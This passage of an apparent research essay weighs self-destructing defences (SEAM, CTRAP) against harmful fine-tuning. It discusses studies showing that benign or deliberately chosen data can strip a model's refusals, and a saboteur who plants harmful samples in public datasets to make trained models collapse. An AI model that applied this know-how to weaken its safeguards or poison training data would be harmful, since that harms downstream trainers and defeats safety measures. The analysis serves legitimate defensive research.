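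Another result is more reassuring for specialists. Wang and colleagues built a second version of the trap with a mathematics dataset in place of Alpaca, and harmful training at the same rate still cut general ability to 40.4. Since this trap opposed only the gradient on mathematics, mathematical and general data must have a good deal in common. If medical records also have much in common with general data, the balance would tip well above 11%.

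SEAM can also learn medicine. After training on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, it scored 51.8% on new questions, against 51.2% for the undefended model. On law and politics, the scores were 53.5% and 52.8%. But short exam questions are very different from hospital records, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues trained on a large specialist dataset with harmful passages scattered through it.

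### Harmless data that weaken refusals

A clinic's training could undo a model's refusals even if the data contained no harmful passages. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report severe cases of this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Aligned models had complied with almost no harmful requests, but after training on only 100 harmless examples, some complied with as many as 85.7%. Accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%.

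Other researchers find much less damage from harmless data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone did not make Wang and colleagues' undefended Llama-2 model more harmful. A different team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), found in *Safety Offset Learning* that the harmless datasets from earlier studies did comparatively modest damage, and that a content filter flagged examples in some of them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in models that process sound as well. The effect is real, but its size ranges from nothing to almost complete loss of refusals.

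Researchers have not agreed on why. One common explanation is that a few unusual examples conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this with sets of strongly conflicting, weakly conflicting and randomly chosen examples, and all three sets did comparable damage. They also cite work attributing the damage to aggressive training settings, which might explain some of the disagreement between studies. Much of their analysis uses a model aligned on a single dataset, and a company's safety training may be harder to undo.

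*Safety Offset Learning* adds that the kind of harmless data matters. The researchers paired harmless requests that the model at first tended to refuse with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these pairs weakened safety far more than ordinary harmless data did, and the effect grew with their share of the dataset. Their explanation is that both harmful and harmless examples can teach the model to answer instead of refusing. A clinic's questions about overdoses are the kind of harmless request that a cautious model refuses. But the researchers constructed their examples deliberately, so real records may have a milder effect.

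If harmful and harmless data can change a model in the same way, a trap built to respond to that change might go off on harmless data. SEAM's trap already goes off on kinds of harmful data that the defender didn't use to build it. When Wang and colleagues used half of BeaverTails' fourteen categories of harm to prepare a model and attacked it with the other half, its general ability score still fell to 33.7 at a learning rate of 0.0001. This protects well against unfamiliar attacks, but it also means the defender doesn't fully control what sets off the trap.

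The most relevant test of a false trigger is the earlier one, in which training on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless left SEAM's general ability intact. That test used LoRA, a gentle training method, but self-destruction still had some chance of being triggered, because LoRA training on purely harmful data lowered ability to between 43.6 and 48.6, depending on the settings. The result may not hold for a large dataset, because Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protects refusals when there is little training data, but less so as the data grow.

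Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protects refusals when there is little training data, and that the protection weakens as the data grow.

Lost refusals are also much easier to repair than a collapsed model. Retraining did not restore the collapsed SEAM model, but Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with a few safety examples. Making answers begin with refusal-style words halved the attacks' success without any training. Guo and colleagues infer that the network still represents which requests are harmful and has only stopped turning this into a refusal. The study of audio models reaches a similar conclusion. An innocent trainer with an undefended model can therefore repair the damage easily if somebody notices it.

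### The saboteur

Many people train models on datasets that someone else compiled, and a saboteur could plant harmful samples in one. An undefended model trained on that dataset may become unsafe. A model that resists the harmful training stays safe and useful, so the sabotage fails. A self-destructing model may collapse, which would ruin the work of anyone who trained it on that dataset.

In this case the defence gives a saboteur a new way to do harm. The saboteur, who might be a rival of the company that released the model, is the only one who gains, and the victims bear the whole loss. Reason (B) is strongest here, because the saboteur gains nothing if the model keeps working.

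*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes planted data from its review, on the grounds that someone who runs harmful fine-tuning has no need to hide it. That makes sense for a fraudster with downloaded weights. But with a collapse defence, an attacker who hides harmful data in someone else's training set could make the model collapse, so a defender who adopts one has to consider sabotage even if it was not the original concern.

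SEAM's results on mixed data suggest that sabotage would be difficult. At the learning rate in that test, the model did not collapse even when one example in five was harmful, and people would probably notice that much harmful text in a popular dataset. But the test used ordinary harmful pairs. A saboteur could choose samples for their effect, and those samples might not look harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* discarded every pair that a moderation model flagged, about 8.7% of them, and the remaining pairs still weakened refusals. Neither defence's tests include a saboteur, so it is unclear whether data of this kind would trigger SEAM or CTRAP.

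A defender could measure the smallest share of harmful training data that lowers the model's general ability by five points, testing several learning rates and using samples that an opponent has chosen. Sabotage would be a minor worry if that share were 30%, but a serious risk for anyone who trains on public data if it were 1%.

### The safety team

Some people have permission to train models towards harm. OpenAI did so to estimate the worst that hostile training could do to gpt-oss. Rosati and colleagues ask researchers to test defences this way, using as many samples or passes through the data as possible.

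If the model collapses, the team learns that the trap works under those settings and very little else. It cannot measure how capable a harmful version would be, or whether training on one kind of harm leads to others. The team might also be reassured by the collapse, even though a more careful attacker would have avoided it. The collapse makes the research less useful to the public without hindering any attacker.

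If the model keeps working, the team can follow its refusals step by step and see where they weaken. But a model that resists harmful training will also hinder a team that needs a harmful model, for instance to test a filter on its answers. That team needs the undefended weights, which the developer has but outside researchers usually don't. So (B) is right that collapse hurts people doing legitimate work, but a model that meets (B) gives them only part of what they want.

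Permission also has to come from people, because a trap in the weights cannot take a model's purpose into account the way a website's operators can. Hugging Face banned GPT-4chan, a model trained explicitly for harmful ends, but according to Rosati and colleagues, its guidelines do not explicitly forbid most of the toxic and "evil" models on the site, some of which exist for research.

### The fraudster

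Suppose a fraudster downloads the weights and trains the model on scam messages. If the model collapses, the fraudster loses one training run but still has the original file, and nobody else is worse off. Otherwise, only the fraudster benefits from its remaining usefulness, so reason (B) gives a defender no grounds for wanting the model to keep working.

One objection to immunization in general is that a model that has resisted harmful training is still capable, so a criminal can misuse it in other ways. Rosati and colleagues give phishing as an example of harm, and an email that imitates a bank reads much like a real email from one. A model that refuses to write a scam may still write a polite payment reminder, and the fraudster can then change the account number.

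The objection is correct, but it does little to support collapse. The fraudster could have gotten the payment reminder from the downloaded model before training it, and can still get it from the original file after a collapse. A defender worried about such uses has a reason to release a less capable model, or no model, since breaking one copy of a capable model does not prevent them.

The objection has more force when resistance is incomplete. If two models both give harmful answers to a third of harmful requests, but one is as capable as before and the other is barely coherent, the capable one is more dangerous. BECON's harmfulness reached about this level when the attacker raised the learning rate fivefold. Insisting on (B) would have no downside if the model were strongly resistant, but no defence so far has shown strong resistance, so a defender who insists on (B) today accepts that some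 attackers will end up with a model that is both harmful and capable.

### Innocent and hostile training runs

The same defence has to serve all four people, so it matters how often the trap goes off by mistake. Suppose that people train a published model 10,000 times and that 100 of these runs are hostile. The trap ruins 90 of the hostile runs. If it also ruins 1% of the 9,900 harmless runs, that is 99 runs, so most of the people with a broken model have done nothing wrong. If the error rate is 0.1%, it ruins about ten harmless runs. These figures are invented, and there have been far too few tests of SEAM and CTRAP to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 harmless runs without a collapse.

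A ruined training run also does more harm to a clinic than to a fraudster. The clinic may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software, or give up on the model.

Severe enough harm can outweigh all of this. Ruining 99 innocent projects is a lot of damage to do just to make 90 fraudsters start again. If the hostile runs were attempts to get help with a biological weapon, many defenders would accept that damage, as long as the collapse stopped some of those attempts.
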